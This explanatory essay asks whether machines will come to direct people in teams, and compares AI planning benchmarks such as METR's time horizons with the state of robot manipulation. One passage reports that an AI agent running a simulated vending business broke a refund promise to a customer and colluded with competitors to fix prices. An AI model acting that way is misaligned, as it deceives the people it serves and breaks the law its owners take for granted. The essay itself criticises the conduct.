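# Machine planning, physical skill and human authority in human-machine teams

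## What is claimed about machine thinking, machine bodies and who leads?

A human-machine team is a group of people and machines doing interdependent parts of one job. Amazon's warehouses use such teams. Software works out which goods must go where, and workers called pickers walk to the locations shown on a handheld device and collect the items. In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, the philosophers Sparrow and Henschke (2023) describe the warehouse as perhaps the most prominent civilian example of a team led by a machine, and they expect more teams like it. Their reasoning combines an old observation, that computers calculate well but handle objects badly, with a newer worry about who gives the orders at work and in war.

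"Leading" covers several things, which the warehouse example helps to distinguish. Planning means choosing and ordering actions to reach a goal, and in the warehouse software does most of it. Manipulation means changing the position or state of objects by touching them, such as lifting a bottle out of a bin or turning a box so that it fits. The picker still does this. Navigation means moving through a space without needing to handle anything in it, and machines have been taking it over. Sparrow and Henschke describe robotic forklifts and storage units that bring the bins to a table, where a person lifts out the goods and packs them.

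Authority is the recognised right to set goals, overrule decisions and stop work, together with the duty to answer for the result. At Amazon, this authority belongs to the managers, not the software. Effective control is the practical ability to change what the team does, and a person with formal authority may lack it. If a manager told the pickers to work without their devices for an afternoon, they could not find the items, because an algorithm stores goods wherever they will be quickest to collect and no product has a fixed place. The managers can still change or replace the software, but during a shift it exercises a good deal of the control.

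### The observation about skill

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it was comparatively easy to get a computer to adult level at checkers or on intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This is the best-known statement of what is now called Moravec's paradox, the general pattern that much of what people find hard is easy for computers, and vice versa.

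*The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) describes some of the history of the gap between machine reasoning and physical skill. In the early 1970s, laboratories at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to their computers. Pure reasoning programs then did their jobs about as well as college freshmen, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table and often failed completely. By 1991, Carnegie Mellon had two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level if somebody typed in the moves, but a robot that could find and move ordinary chess pieces was still complex and unreliable. Moravec attributed the difference to the very long time evolution had spent on seeing and moving. He estimated that the average computer was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow reasoning such as chess, and a million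 times less capable at perceiving and moving in the real world. These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates from someone who reckoned brain power in computations per second, not measurements of robots at work.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, drew on introspection. In a section of *The Society of Mind* (1986) titled *Easy Things Are Hard*, he wrote that "we're least aware of what our minds do best." If he is right, people will misjudge which jobs are hard to automate, because they don't notice themselves doing the most intricate ones. The computer scientist Donald Knuth, whom Sparrow and Henschke quote, said that AI had succeeded at essentially everything that requires "thinking" but had failed at most of what people and animals do without it. His remark appears in a 2010 history of the field, so it is at least sixteen years old. Neither he nor the other two were discussing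 who should give orders in a human-machine team.

### Centaurs and minotaurs

Paul Scharre, a defence analyst who had led the group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, made the centaur the standard image for such teams in military writing. A centaur has a human head and torso on a horse's body, and in a centaur team a human directs machines. *The Human Element in Robotic Warfare* (Scharre, 2015) took the word from "advanced chess", which Garry Kasparov founded after losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue. In advanced chess, a human player tries out moves on a chess program and then decides. Scharre argued that armies should work the same way because machines are fast and precise at narrow tasks but brittle, meaning that they fail badly outside the conditions their programmers foresaw, whereas people adapt. In *AI* (2023), a US Army War College podcast debate with Sparrow,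 he later granted that chess programs had become so strong that the human partner only gets in the way.

Sparrow and Henschke reverse the figure. In a minotaur team, named after the Greek monster with a bull's head and a man's body, a machine directs humans. Their own wording is broader because it covers people "under the control, supervision, or command of artificial intelligence", and supervision is much weaker than command. Although they write about armed forces, where people still have to carry, load and repair things, their working examples are civilian. The most ordinary, which they gave in an interview about the article, is scheduling software that selects which offices need cleaning and makes sure that there are cleaners, while a person empties the bins.

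They also concede that the contrast is overdrawn, and that the right label depends on where one draws the boundary of the team. In the US Army War College podcast, Sparrow used taxis as an example. People imagine a future in which a passenger tells a robot car where to go, but for now they have Uber, where an algorithm tells a human where to drive. Even with robot taxis, a person would still run the company. By the same reasoning, the picker and the device make a minotaur, while Amazon as a whole, with its executives at the top, looks like a centaur. Who leads therefore depends on which team is meant, and the picker spends the working day in the smaller one.

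### The argument in four steps

Set out in order, the case for expecting minotaurs runs like this:

1. AI does a team's cognitive tasks better, relative to people, than robots do its physical tasks.
2. AI is improving faster than robotics.
3. Teams give each part of the work to whoever does it best.
4. So machines will direct and people will carry out.

Sparrow and Henschke explicitly assert the conclusion and the claims about skill and speed. They mostly leave the rule about dividing the work implicit.

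The claim about relative skill compares how well machines plan relative to human planners with how well robots do physical work relative to human packers, cleaners or loaders. Checking it requires results on the team's actual tasks, measured against people who do those tasks for a living. A chess rating, for example, is poor evidence about warehouse scheduling. In the podcast, Sparrow said that ChatGPT could probably write passable orders for deploying troops, while no robot could go over and empty a wastepaper basket. This contrast is loose because "passable" describes how the orders read, not whether they would work.

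A relative advantage in planning also does not mean that machines plan better than people. Suppose a machine plans 90 per cent as well as a person and packs 20 per cent as well. The claim about relative skill is then true, but the person is still better at both jobs. A team that gives each job to whoever does it best would therefore give both to the person. The machine would get the planning only if human hours were scarce and the employer preferred to use them for packing, an allocation based on what economists call comparative advantage. The argument holds only if machines plan better than people outright, or if human labour is scarce enough for comparative advantage to determine who does what.

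Evidence that teams follow any such rule would have to come from how designers, employers and commanders have divided work in practice. Cost, law, liability, habit and professional pride could all lead them to depart from it. Scharre's example of professional pride in the podcast is the navy's move from sail to steam, which met resistance because a sailor's job was seen as climbing masts, not turning wrenches in an engine room.

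Supporting the claim about speed requires comparable measures of progress in AI and robotics over the same years. Their relative speed affects how long the arrangement would last. If robotics caught up, the picker would lose the lifting as well as the planning, and that would not put a person back in charge of the team. Sparrow and Henschke see a further difficulty in that the software that would let robots cope with cluttered, uncertain places might also make AI better at strategy and command.

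Judging by the texts, I think the argument is weakest in its last step, from planning a job to leading it, because a machine could plan a job without leading it.

A driver with a route planner still decides where to go. In 2015 Scharre asked whether piloting an aircraft means physically working the controls or commanding the aircraft and being responsible for its mission. He wrote that it had historically meant both, and that automation is separating them. Like Sparrow and Henschke, the Modern War Institute's *Neocentaur* starts from the lag in robotics, but it keeps the centaur as its model and proposes that generative AI take over knowledge work in headquarters.

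The argument that planning machines will come to direct people also assumes that people will follow the plans. Sparrow and Henschke base this assumption on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. They argue that once a system is usually right, overriding it begins to look reckless, and its advice comes to have the force of an order. Testing this claim would require knowing how often people overrule the machine, whether they have time to do so, whether they are right when they do, and what happens to them afterwards.

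### Doing a task and having authority over it

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, separates three roles that a human operator can play. As essential operator, the person does something the system needs in order to work; as moral agent, they judge whether the act is appropriate at all; and as fail-safe, they step in when the machine fails or circumstances change. In his clearest example, machines perform the essential task of keeping a hospital patient on life support alive, and people decide whether to continue. People would still make that decision however much the ventilator improved. On an airliner, automation can do the flying while the pilots serve largely as a fail-safe.

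Scharre expects machines to take over the essential operator's work in many fields, but thinks the other two human roles, fail-safe and moral agent, are far harder to automate. A human is useful as a fail-safe because people cope with surprises better than machines do, an advantage that could disappear as the human partner's did in chess. The moral agent's role depends partly on judgement, but also on being someone who can answer for the decision.

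The reverse also happens, when a person has authority but little control. Scharre's model of good teaming is C-RAM, an American system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. Its radars find and track the rounds; an operator verifies the target, checks for friendly aircraft and presses the button that authorises fire. Sparrow and Henschke suspect that this is already a minotaur, because an operator who is unlikely ever to contradict the machine adds little beyond formal approval. They accept that the operator authorises fire, but disagree with Scharre about what that person can be expected to do. Scharre himself warns that without the right training and culture, the human would be in the loop in name only.

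### "Will" and "should"

The four steps end in a forecast that machines will direct people. Sparrow and Henschke also argue that there will often be an ethical imperative to put soldiers under a machine's direction, since quicker and better decisions would prevent friendly fire and save lives. They raise the objections that this treats people as mere tools, subjects them to arbitrary power, and would leave bereaved parents not knowing whom to blame. In the podcast, Sparrow went further and firmly opposed letting a machine decide to start a war, though he said the logic driving machines into battlefield command creates pressure to let them make that decision too.

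Facts about skill, rates of progress, the division of work and the habit of overruling could in principle confirm or refute the forecast. The case for machines directing people depends on some of the same facts, because a machine that plans badly should not be in charge. It also depends on how the people who carry out the plans fare, and on judgments that no performance test can supply about whether better results are enough to justify directing a person and who must answer when the plan goes wrong. In the podcast, Scharre asked whether some tasks belong to people "not because the machines cannot do them but because they should not".

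Writers can also slide from saying what ought to happen to saying what will. "Human judgment will always be required in combat," Scharre wrote in 2015. If an army stopped asking for that judgement, the sentence would be false as a forecast but would still stand as a demand.

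## How large is the gap between machine planning and robot skill today?

The case for machine-led teams starts from the premise that machines compare better with people at planning than robots do at physical work. In 2026, results in both areas vary too much for a single number to describe the gap. A program can prove that a delivery route is the shortest possible, but in November researchers found that none of the AI tests language models had designed for them were useful. Robot arms pick thousands of kinds of goods in warehouses, but no robot can assemble a flat-pack dressing table.

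Much of this variation comes from how completely the task is defined. A task is closed if its rules, options and measure of success are all fully specified, and open otherwise. Ordering delivery stops by distance is closed, while deciding what a delivery firm should do about falling sales is open. Physical jobs differ in a similar way, since a warehouse can keep its bins and lighting the same from day to day and a family kitchen can't.

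### Why routing suits a computer

A van driver with parcels for ten addresses can go to any of the ten first, any of the other nine second, and so on, which gives 3,628,800 possible orders. With fifteen addresses there are about 1.3 trillion. A program that checked a million orders a second would take under four seconds to check them all for ten addresses, but fifteen days for fifteen addresses and about 77,000 years for twenty.

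Routing programs avoid this by ruling out most orders without trying them. The textbook method, branch and bound, first finds a passable route with a quick rule, such as always driving to the nearest address left. Say this route is 60 kilometres long. The program then builds other routes one stop at a time. Suppose the first three stops of a route in the fifteen-stop problem take 40 kilometres. The van must still reach each of the other twelve addresses by some road, so the program adds up the shortest road into each and gets 25 kilometres. No route that begins this way can be shorter than 65 kilometres, so the program discards all 479 million of them at once. Whenever it completes a route shorter than the best so far, that route becomes the new best. When no routes remain to examine, the best one found is certain to be the shortest.

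In 2006 the mathematicians David Applegate, Robert Bixby, Vašek Chvátal, William Cook and colleagues used much refined versions of this idea to prove that a tour of 85,900 points on a computer chip was the shortest possible. The proof took more than 136 years of processor time, spread over many machines. A delivery firm rarely needs a proof, and programs that find a very good route without proving it is the shortest are far faster. Machines have outclassed people at this kind of planning for decades.

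The guarantee covers only the information somebody has entered. If a bridge has closed and the map doesn't show it, the shortest route may still cross that bridge. If one parcel holds medicine for a hospital and nobody has set a deadline, the van may reach the hospital last on a route the program counts as perfect.

Language models, which learn from text and don't search systematically, became capable of closed planning later than programs that do. Researchers test them on classical planning problems, in which a formal description lists every object, every permitted action and the goal, and the program must find a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. In late 2025, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp found that OpenAI's GPT-5 solved about as many of these problems as LAMA, an established planning program. When they replaced the meaningful names of objects and actions with arbitrary ones, the language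 models solved fewer. The rules had not changed, so the models must have been relying partly on the meanings of the names.

### Projects that take a person hours or days

Most planning at work is less tidy. The best-known measure of how well language models handle longer jobs comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit. METR gives the same tasks, mainly in software, to people and to AI agents, which are language models that can run programs and act on the results. It then times the people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model is expected to complete half the time. The model itself may finish much sooner. Because the tasks mix planning with the coding that carries out the plan, the horizon measures planning only indirectly.

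METR finds the horizon by fitting a curve to successes and failures. In its simplest form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *h* is the horizon and *b* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. If *b* were 1, the chance would reach 80 per cent only on tasks a quarter as long as the horizon. METR also publishes an 80 per cent horizon, which is much shorter than the 50 per cent horizon reported in headlines.

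The growth has been steep, from 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR's margin of error for the Opus 4.6 figure runs from 5 hours to 66. The model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, leaving too few failures to show where its ability ends.

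METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the results on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. It is easy to train a model to code by rewarding success, because a program can check whether code runs, but checking whether a research direction was a good choice takes longer.

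### How much weight the horizons can bear

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated METR's time horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes people. He found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model whose horizon goes from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though METR's chart shows both as a tenfold gain.

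METR takes the average time of the people who succeeded at a task and treats it as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, allowed for failed attempts, tasks that only a few people tried and tasks that nobody finished. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less certain, because a systematic error as large as the spread between individual testers would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. A 12-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. Changing the tasks had less effect. When METR (2026) re-estimated fourteen models on a new set of tasks in January, most results stayed within the old margins of error. A comparison with people on a particular day therefore depends on the level of the horizon, which is less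 certain than its trend.

A harder objection concerns what the tasks leave out. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin goes through METR's own list of differences between its original tasks and real ones. Every answer had to be scorable by a program, no task involved other agents, few required careful use of a scarce resource, and few punished a mistake. Lee adds that in a real workplace it may be unclear what needs doing, goals shift during a project, and colleagues disagree afterwards about whether somebody did it well. Managers plan under these conditions, so Witkin's objection bears directly on whether the horizons apply to management. His conclusion that the benchmark tells us almost nothing goes too far for software work, but it is a fair warning against assuming that a 12-hour horizon in programming carries over to management.

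Evidence from inside AI companies is mixed. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their own use of AI to argue that agents handle far shorter tasks in real work than METR's trend implies. On his reading, the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the trend predicted. He had little comparable data from Anthropic.

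METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company's models have been improving at an estimated 1.9 times their rate before October 2025, with AI responsible for most of the acceleration by October 2026. In informal polls and interviews, staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Benchmark progress and personal productivity are different measures, but it would be surprising if everyone's productivity had risen twelvefold while the rate of improvement only nearly doubled. The more telling finding about who leads is that human researchers still control the process and use the models largely as research assistants.

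### Goals that nobody spelled out

Business simulations run for longer and leave more decisions to the agent. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has language models manage a vending-machine business for a simulated year, starting with $500. The agent must find suppliers, order stock, set prices and deal with complaints. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average, well ahead of earlier models. The instructions told it to do whatever it took to maximise the bank balance. It promised a customer a refund and then kept the money, and in a version with rival machines it got its competitors to fix prices.

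This was impressive planning towards a stated goal, but it was unacceptable management because the goal left out honesty and the law, which any owner would have taken for granted. The delivery program that sends medicine to the hospital last makes the same kind of error, but a manager can see the missing deadline by looking at the program's settings. An agent running a business for a year makes thousands of decisions, and any of them may depend on something nobody wrote down.

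Planning well over a long task also involves learning from mistakes, however good each separate plan is. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, tests this with a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers. Each model plays repeatedly, and Epoch AI takes its best score from the final two playthroughs, so that early mistakes don't count against a model that learns from them. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that AI systems struggled to learn from the experience.

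Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026) reports that AI agents still fail roughly one in three attempts, even on more limited tasks.

### When language models get a body

Much of this evidence comes from different systems than the evidence about robots. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) is a useful exception. It tested how well general-purpose language models from Anthropic and other companies, the same models that write software, could control simulated robots and, less systematically, a real four-legged one.

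The models did worst when they had to control a robot themselves. One test used a simulated arm in a kitchen, with instructions such as putting a plate on the stove. The model saw pictures of the scene, read the force sensors in the gripper and chose each movement of the hand. The models completed between 0 and 5.5 per cent of tasks. Newer models reached, touched and grasped the right object more often than older ones, but they seldom finished the task. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, improved from 6 to 32 per cent on a smaller set of ten tasks when it could place a cursor on the camera image to find out what object was there and how far away it was.

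In another arrangement, a vision-language-action model, a separate program trained on robot movements, proposed each movement, and the language model could accept, change or replace it. Success rose sharply, but on familiar tasks the movement program did better alone than with any of the language models supervising it. Mythos Preview too often overruled the movement program when accepting its proposal would have worked. On three new tasks that the movement program could not do at all, the best language models had some successes.

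Walking tests separated planning from physical control more cleanly. A ready-made program handled the legs, and the language model only had to set the speed and the direction of turns. The best model scored 54 out of 100 over eleven navigation tasks. One task took away the camera and required no dexterity. The model received an overhead map of an L-shaped hallway and had to write out all the commands in advance. Models learned the short course with a few practice runs, but planning failed on a longer one, where neither Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 completed a single trial even after twenty practice runs.

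Models also performed badly when they lacked information. When invisible walls blocked the way to a visible goal, Opus 4.6 scored 15 per cent and its successor, Opus 4.7, only 3 per cent. In a real office, every model tested failed to walk the robot once around a loop of corridors. Some could not tell when they had reached a turning, and others acted as if they had already taken it. In another run, Opus 4.6 detected a small trash can but classed it as out of the way because it lay left of the centre mark on the camera image. It then walked the robot straight into the can, which caught on one of the robot's legs and was dragged for a couple of metres.

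### What robots do reliably

Purpose-built robots do far better, at least at particular jobs. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, assessed fourteen tasks for Epoch AI in February. They counted only robots that sense their surroundings, decide and act without human control, which excludes most of the robots in today's factories, since those repeat a fixed routine or follow a human operator. For each task they chose the best available robot, whatever its shape, and assigned one of five levels of readiness:

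- **Early research:** robots have shown only fragments of the task. Assembling IKEA furniture and cooking simple meals are at this level.
- **Significant limits in the laboratory:** robots have shown individual skills under severe constraints. Here the two researchers place connecting cables inside a computer case, inserting small objects such as keys, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen and taking out the trash.
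- **Validated in the laboratory:** robots can do most of the task with reasonable reliability under controlled conditions. Examples are sorting packages on a conveyor belt, folding basic laundry and tidying a bedroom.
- **Pilot deployment:** robots do the job in the real world within a limited area or role, such as delivering food or carrying people through an airport.
- **Production deployment:** robots do the job commercially, with proven economic value. Warehouse picking and underwater inspection have got this far.

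All three navigation tasks on the list reached one of the two highest levels, but only one of the eleven industrial and household tasks, warehouse picking, did. Crossing a room and lifting a glass are both physical tasks, so a simple contrast between mind and body hides a large difference between them. An error of ten centimetres rarely matters when a robot crosses a room, but it makes grasping a glass impossible.

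Robot navigation is also limited. Most indoor mobile robots work in places that someone has mapped for them, and food-delivery robots keep to small zones and occasionally get stuck in the road. Mobile robots can also be slow. Amazon's Proteus, which hauls loads of up to 400 kilograms across warehouse floors, travels at about 4 kilometres an hour. But robots can work in difficult surroundings when the task requires little physical contact. The underwater vehicle Hydrus inspects pipes and cables at depths of up to 300 metres, and driverless trucks haul material in remote mines.

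Warehouse picking received its production rating because of two robots, Amazon's Vulcan and Boston Dynamics' Stretch. Vulcan is a fixed arm that takes goods out of storage pods and stows others in compartments, adjusting its grip to anything from a bottle to a bag of Skittles. It works at close to human speed and calls for a person when it can't handle an item. Amazon designed the workspace around the robot, which operates in an area closed to people and has very little room to move up, down or sideways. Sparrow and Henschke used Amazon's pickers as their example, so Vulcan takes over part of the job that the argument for minotaurs leaves to human hands. Stretch unloads heavy cardboard boxes from containers, apparently faster than people do, but an employee has to bring it to the right spot first.

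Rivière and Denain put the reliability of such warehouse robots above 99 per cent, and possibly at 99.9. They base this on interviews with roboticists, because the operators don't publish counts. A robot fails ten times in a thousand picks at 99 per cent reliability and once at 99.9 per cent, a difference that matters a good deal to the people on call.

Folding cloth napkins is another simple, uniform task. A robot from DYNA Robotics worked for 24 hours without human help and folded more than 850, with a success rate of 99.4 per cent. Rivière and Denain put its speed at roughly 60 per cent of a person's. The robot averaged about 100 seconds per napkin, so a person would take about a minute, which seems slow unless the fold was elaborate. The success rate is more impressive than the speed. The company has since folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and clients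 or checkers accepted 99 per cent of them.

### What happens when objects and places vary

Clothes are harder to fold than napkins. Robots from Physical Intelligence, a company that trains general-purpose models for robots, successfully folded T-shirts and shorts 95 per cent of the time, but harder items such as jeans 75 per cent of the time. Folding an inside-out T-shirt took about twenty times as long as a person would need.

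That last task comes from an Olympics of chores proposed by the roboticist Benjie Holson. According to Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World*, he proposed it in disappointment after watching robots play soccer and box at a tournament in Beijing in 2025. The chores include using a dog-waste bag and cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hands. Physical Intelligence took up the challenge, and Rivière and Denain report an average success rate of around 52 per cent. The company had collected under nine hours of training data for most of these tasks, so the robots had practised those chores. In the key-turning test, the robot lined up the key without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had learned that particular lock.

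Such demonstrations usually leave out transfer, a robot's ability to do a task with objects or in places it was not trained on. Physical Intelligence has some of the best evidence for it. One of its models folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home, and another tidied bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, although it often failed on the first try. For most other household chores, nobody has shown transfer. A robot that needs retraining whenever its owner buys different pans is not much use in a home, but a warehouse can often avoid the problem by keeping its objects and layout the same.

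Furniture assembly is among the hardest tasks for robots, and they are still far from being able to do it. The closest attempt that Rivière and Denain found was a robot at Berkeley that holds planks in position for a simple shelf. It handles only one type of plank, the last plank has special handles, and a person does all the screwing.

*MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (Guru, Argus and colleagues, 2026), a newer and stricter test published in October, tried five general-purpose robot programs in simulated indoor scenes without any practice on the tasks. The tasks included picking out an object among clutter, taking one from a drawer, lifting a hot pan by its handle and stacking blocks from largest to smallest. The best success rate on any of the eight tasks was just under 27 per cent, for grasping an object by the right part. All five programs scored zero on objects inside drawers and other containers,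 and none stacked the blocks more than twice in a thousand attempts. With five or more other objects near the target, success at picking it up fell by over half, almost entirely because the robot arm went for the wrong object.

Their results need careful interpretation. All five programs had learned from the same robot recordings, which rarely include the conditions tested, and the researchers suspect that this is why they fail alike. On one task, finding a ball under one of two mugs, the programs were almost certain to fail because they can't use what they saw earlier. Guru and colleagues also list a planner that succeeds 100 per cent of the time, but they had excluded every scene in which it failed, and it had information about object positions that the other programs lacked. Its score shows only that the tasks were possible. TiPToP, a planning system that uses an AI model to interpret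 the camera image, is a fairer comparison. It did nearly twice as well as the best general-purpose program at picking objects from clutter, but it also got much worse as clutter increased.

Guru and colleagues call real-world manipulation "a reasoning problem before it is a control problem." When a robot reaches for the wrong object, its arm may still move perfectly well, which supports their view. Some of what looks like clumsiness is a failure to understand the scene, so part of the supposed gap between thinking and handling lies within the robot's thinking.

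### Humanoids at work

Humanoid robots attract the most attention because they could, in principle, take over work in places built for people, but their makers and customers report modest results. Jacobs reports in *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans* that UBTech, a manufacturer in Shenzhen, admits its Walker S2 is only 30 to 50 per cent as productive as a human worker. The robot does controlled, repetitive jobs such as carrying parts between stations, stacking boxes and looking for defects, and a person has to change its hands when the task changes. UBTech hopes to reach 80 per cent by 2027.

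BMW has tried a humanoid from the American company Figure AI at its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The robot takes components out of containers, puts them in a trolley and pulls the trolley. Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster*, citing the New York Times, quotes BMW's logistics chief Ulrich Wieland as saying that such robots are "still slower than humans," but he did not say by how much. In an hour-long unedited film, a Figure robot sorting packages was over 95 per cent reliable and about four times slower than an average worker.

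A slow robot can still be useful if it works long hours. Rivière and Denain found that robots typically take 3 to 10 times as long as people, and point out that a machine can make up for this by working 20 hours a day. Compared with a single eight-hour human shift, though, 20 hours is only enough if the robot takes no more than two and a half times as long as a person. A robot that takes three times as long does less than seven hours' worth of human work in 20 hours, and one that takes ten times as long does two. If UBTech's figure refers to output per hour, a Walker S2 would do between six and ten hours' worth, close to one human shift. Whether it saved money would then depend on its price and the cost of supervision and repairs. Speed matters less in a home, where laundry can usually take all afternoon.

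Published results probably overstate what robots can do. Companies choose which videos to release, often speed them up and seldom show failures. Independent testing is expensive because somebody has to reset the scene after every attempt. RoboArena ranks robot programs by having volunteers compare them in pairs, but It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams that signed up as judges often did not complete their assigned evaluations. Language-model benchmarks can be gamed, but anyone can rerun them at far lower cost.

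### Comparing like with like

The headline figures for machine planning and robot skill use different standards of reliability. METR's best-known figure is the length of task that a model completes half the time, but a warehouse would not accept a robot that dropped half its parcels. If the simple formula for METR's curve held with *b* equal to 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon at 50 per cent would reach 99 per cent only on tasks that take a person about seven minutes or less. This calculation assumes the slope and goes far outside the range where the data are reliable, but it shows how much of machine planning's apparent lead over machine handling can come from a lower standard of reliability.

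The gap remains when the standards are closer. Ticong (2026) reports in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* that robots fail roughly 88 per cent of household tasks, according to Stanford's AI Index, which also gives the failure rate of one in three for AI agents. The tasks are not equally difficult, so subtracting one figure from the other would be meaningless. Still, the robots' higher failure rate is consistent with the results of Berman and colleagues, whose models could write working software but rarely put a plate on a stove.

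Machines are strong at both planning and manipulation on closed tasks, but planning is ahead because its results can be proved, while a robot offers 99 per cent reliability. Loosening the task hurts both, and it hurts manipulation more. This reasonably supports the claim that machines are better at planning than at manipulation. It gives less support to the stronger claim that machines plan better than people, which the argument depends on when human labour isn't scarce. Machines do plan better than people on routes and other closed problems, which cover much of what a warehouse system decides during a shift. The evidence from 2026 doesn't show that they are better at choosing goals, setting research directions or running a business in a way its owner could defend.

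| Kind of task | Well-supported result | Compared with people | Where it breaks down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed planning, such as ordering delivery stops | Shortest tour of 85,900 points, proven in 2006 | Far better | Facts or goals that nobody entered |
| Open planning, such as software and research projects | Half of software tasks that take a programmer about 12 hours, with a margin from 5 to 66 hours (Lee) | Faster at much coding; worse at the judgement tasks METR tried (Newsroom America) | Unclear goals, missing information, results that are hard to check |
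| Navigation, such as moving goods or inspecting pipes | All three assessed tasks in pilot or production use (Rivière and Denain) | Often slower indoors; able to work where people can't easily go | Unmapped places; general language models lose track of where they are (Berman and colleagues) |
| Simple manipulation, such as warehouse picking or folding napkins | Above 99 per cent reliability (Rivière and Denain) | From about 60 per cent of human speed to apparently faster than people | Items or layouts outside the designed range |
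| Varied manipulation, such as chores and assembly | About 52 per cent on Physical Intelligence's hard chores; under 30 per cent in simulated scenes without practice (Guru and colleagues) | Typically 3 to 10 times slower and much less reliable | Clutter, unfamiliar objects, jobs with many steps |

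## Why is physical interaction harder for machines than calculation?

A program that plans a van's route through ten addresses has 3.6 million possible orders to consider, but it has every fact it needs before it starts. A robot picking up a glass of water has far fewer options, but it also has far less information. It starts without measurements of how slippery the glass is, how full it is, or where its own fingertips are to the millimetre, and it can get some of these only by touching the glass. This causes several engineering problems, and roboticists disagree about which matters most. The answer affects how long people will keep doing the physical work in teams where software does the planning.

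### The moment of touch

Before a robot's finger touches a glass, the force between them is zero, and a position error of half a millimetre is harmless. After contact, the force rises steeply. If the finger and glass together yield by one millimetre for every 20 newtons, about the weight of two litres of water, the same half-millimetre error adds 10 newtons to the force on the glass. A controller that tracks only position measures the same error in both cases.

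The robot also has to decide how hard to squeeze. Two fingers can hold the glass as long as 2*μN* is at least *mg*, where *N* is the force with which each finger presses, *mg* is the weight of the glass, and *μ* is the coefficient of friction, which is lower for slippery surfaces. Say a full glass weighs 4 newtons. If *μ* is 0.5, each finger must press with 4 newtons, but if condensation lowers *μ* to 0.2, each must press with 10. A photograph doesn't show *μ*. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, points out that friction depends on microscopic variations in the surface and keeps changing during a movement. He writes in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025) that less than a millimetre can make the difference between carrying a glass of water and dropping it.

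Small errors in angle matter more when a machine handles a key or a tool. A key that enters a lock at a slight tilt wedges against the sides, and pushing harder wedges it tighter. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) describes a robot driving a screw 3 millimetres wide. The screwdriver's tip is about 10 centimetres from the robot's grip, so a one-degree error in the wrist moves the tip by 1.7 millimetres, more than half the width of the screw. The company's general-purpose model picked up the screwdriver well but struggled to line it up with the screw.

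Engineers have had a partial remedy for more than forty years. They program the arm to behave as if a spring and a shock absorber connected it to its target. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026), Scott Kuindersma, formerly of Boston Dynamics, describes an arm writing on a whiteboard. The imaginary spring is soft in the direction pointing into the board and stiff along its surface, so the pen keeps a light pressure while it draws accurate lines. If the spring gives way by a millimetre for every half newton, a half-millimetre error changes the force by only a quarter of a newton. But somebody has to choose those settings, which takes detailed knowledge of the robot, the surroundings and the task.

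Most of today's learned robot programs control positions, and they often compensate for the limits of this approach by moving the robot slowly. Pulkit Agrawal of MIT compares this to pushing a chair with a car, which a driver can do accurately only at very low speed. Relying on position control helps explain why Boston Dynamics' Atlas moves fluidly across an empty floor but sluggishly while it grasps car parts.

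Robots can manage physical contact when the parts are known and accessible. Rivière and Denain cite an experiment in which a robot inserted four kinds of rigid connector without failure, at 27 seconds each. They also report that the battery maker CATL claims humanoid robots can plug in connectors on flexible cables at human speed with 99 per cent reliability. No one has yet tried using a robot to wire the inside of a desktop computer, where the ports are hard to see and the gripper may not fit.

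### What a camera misses

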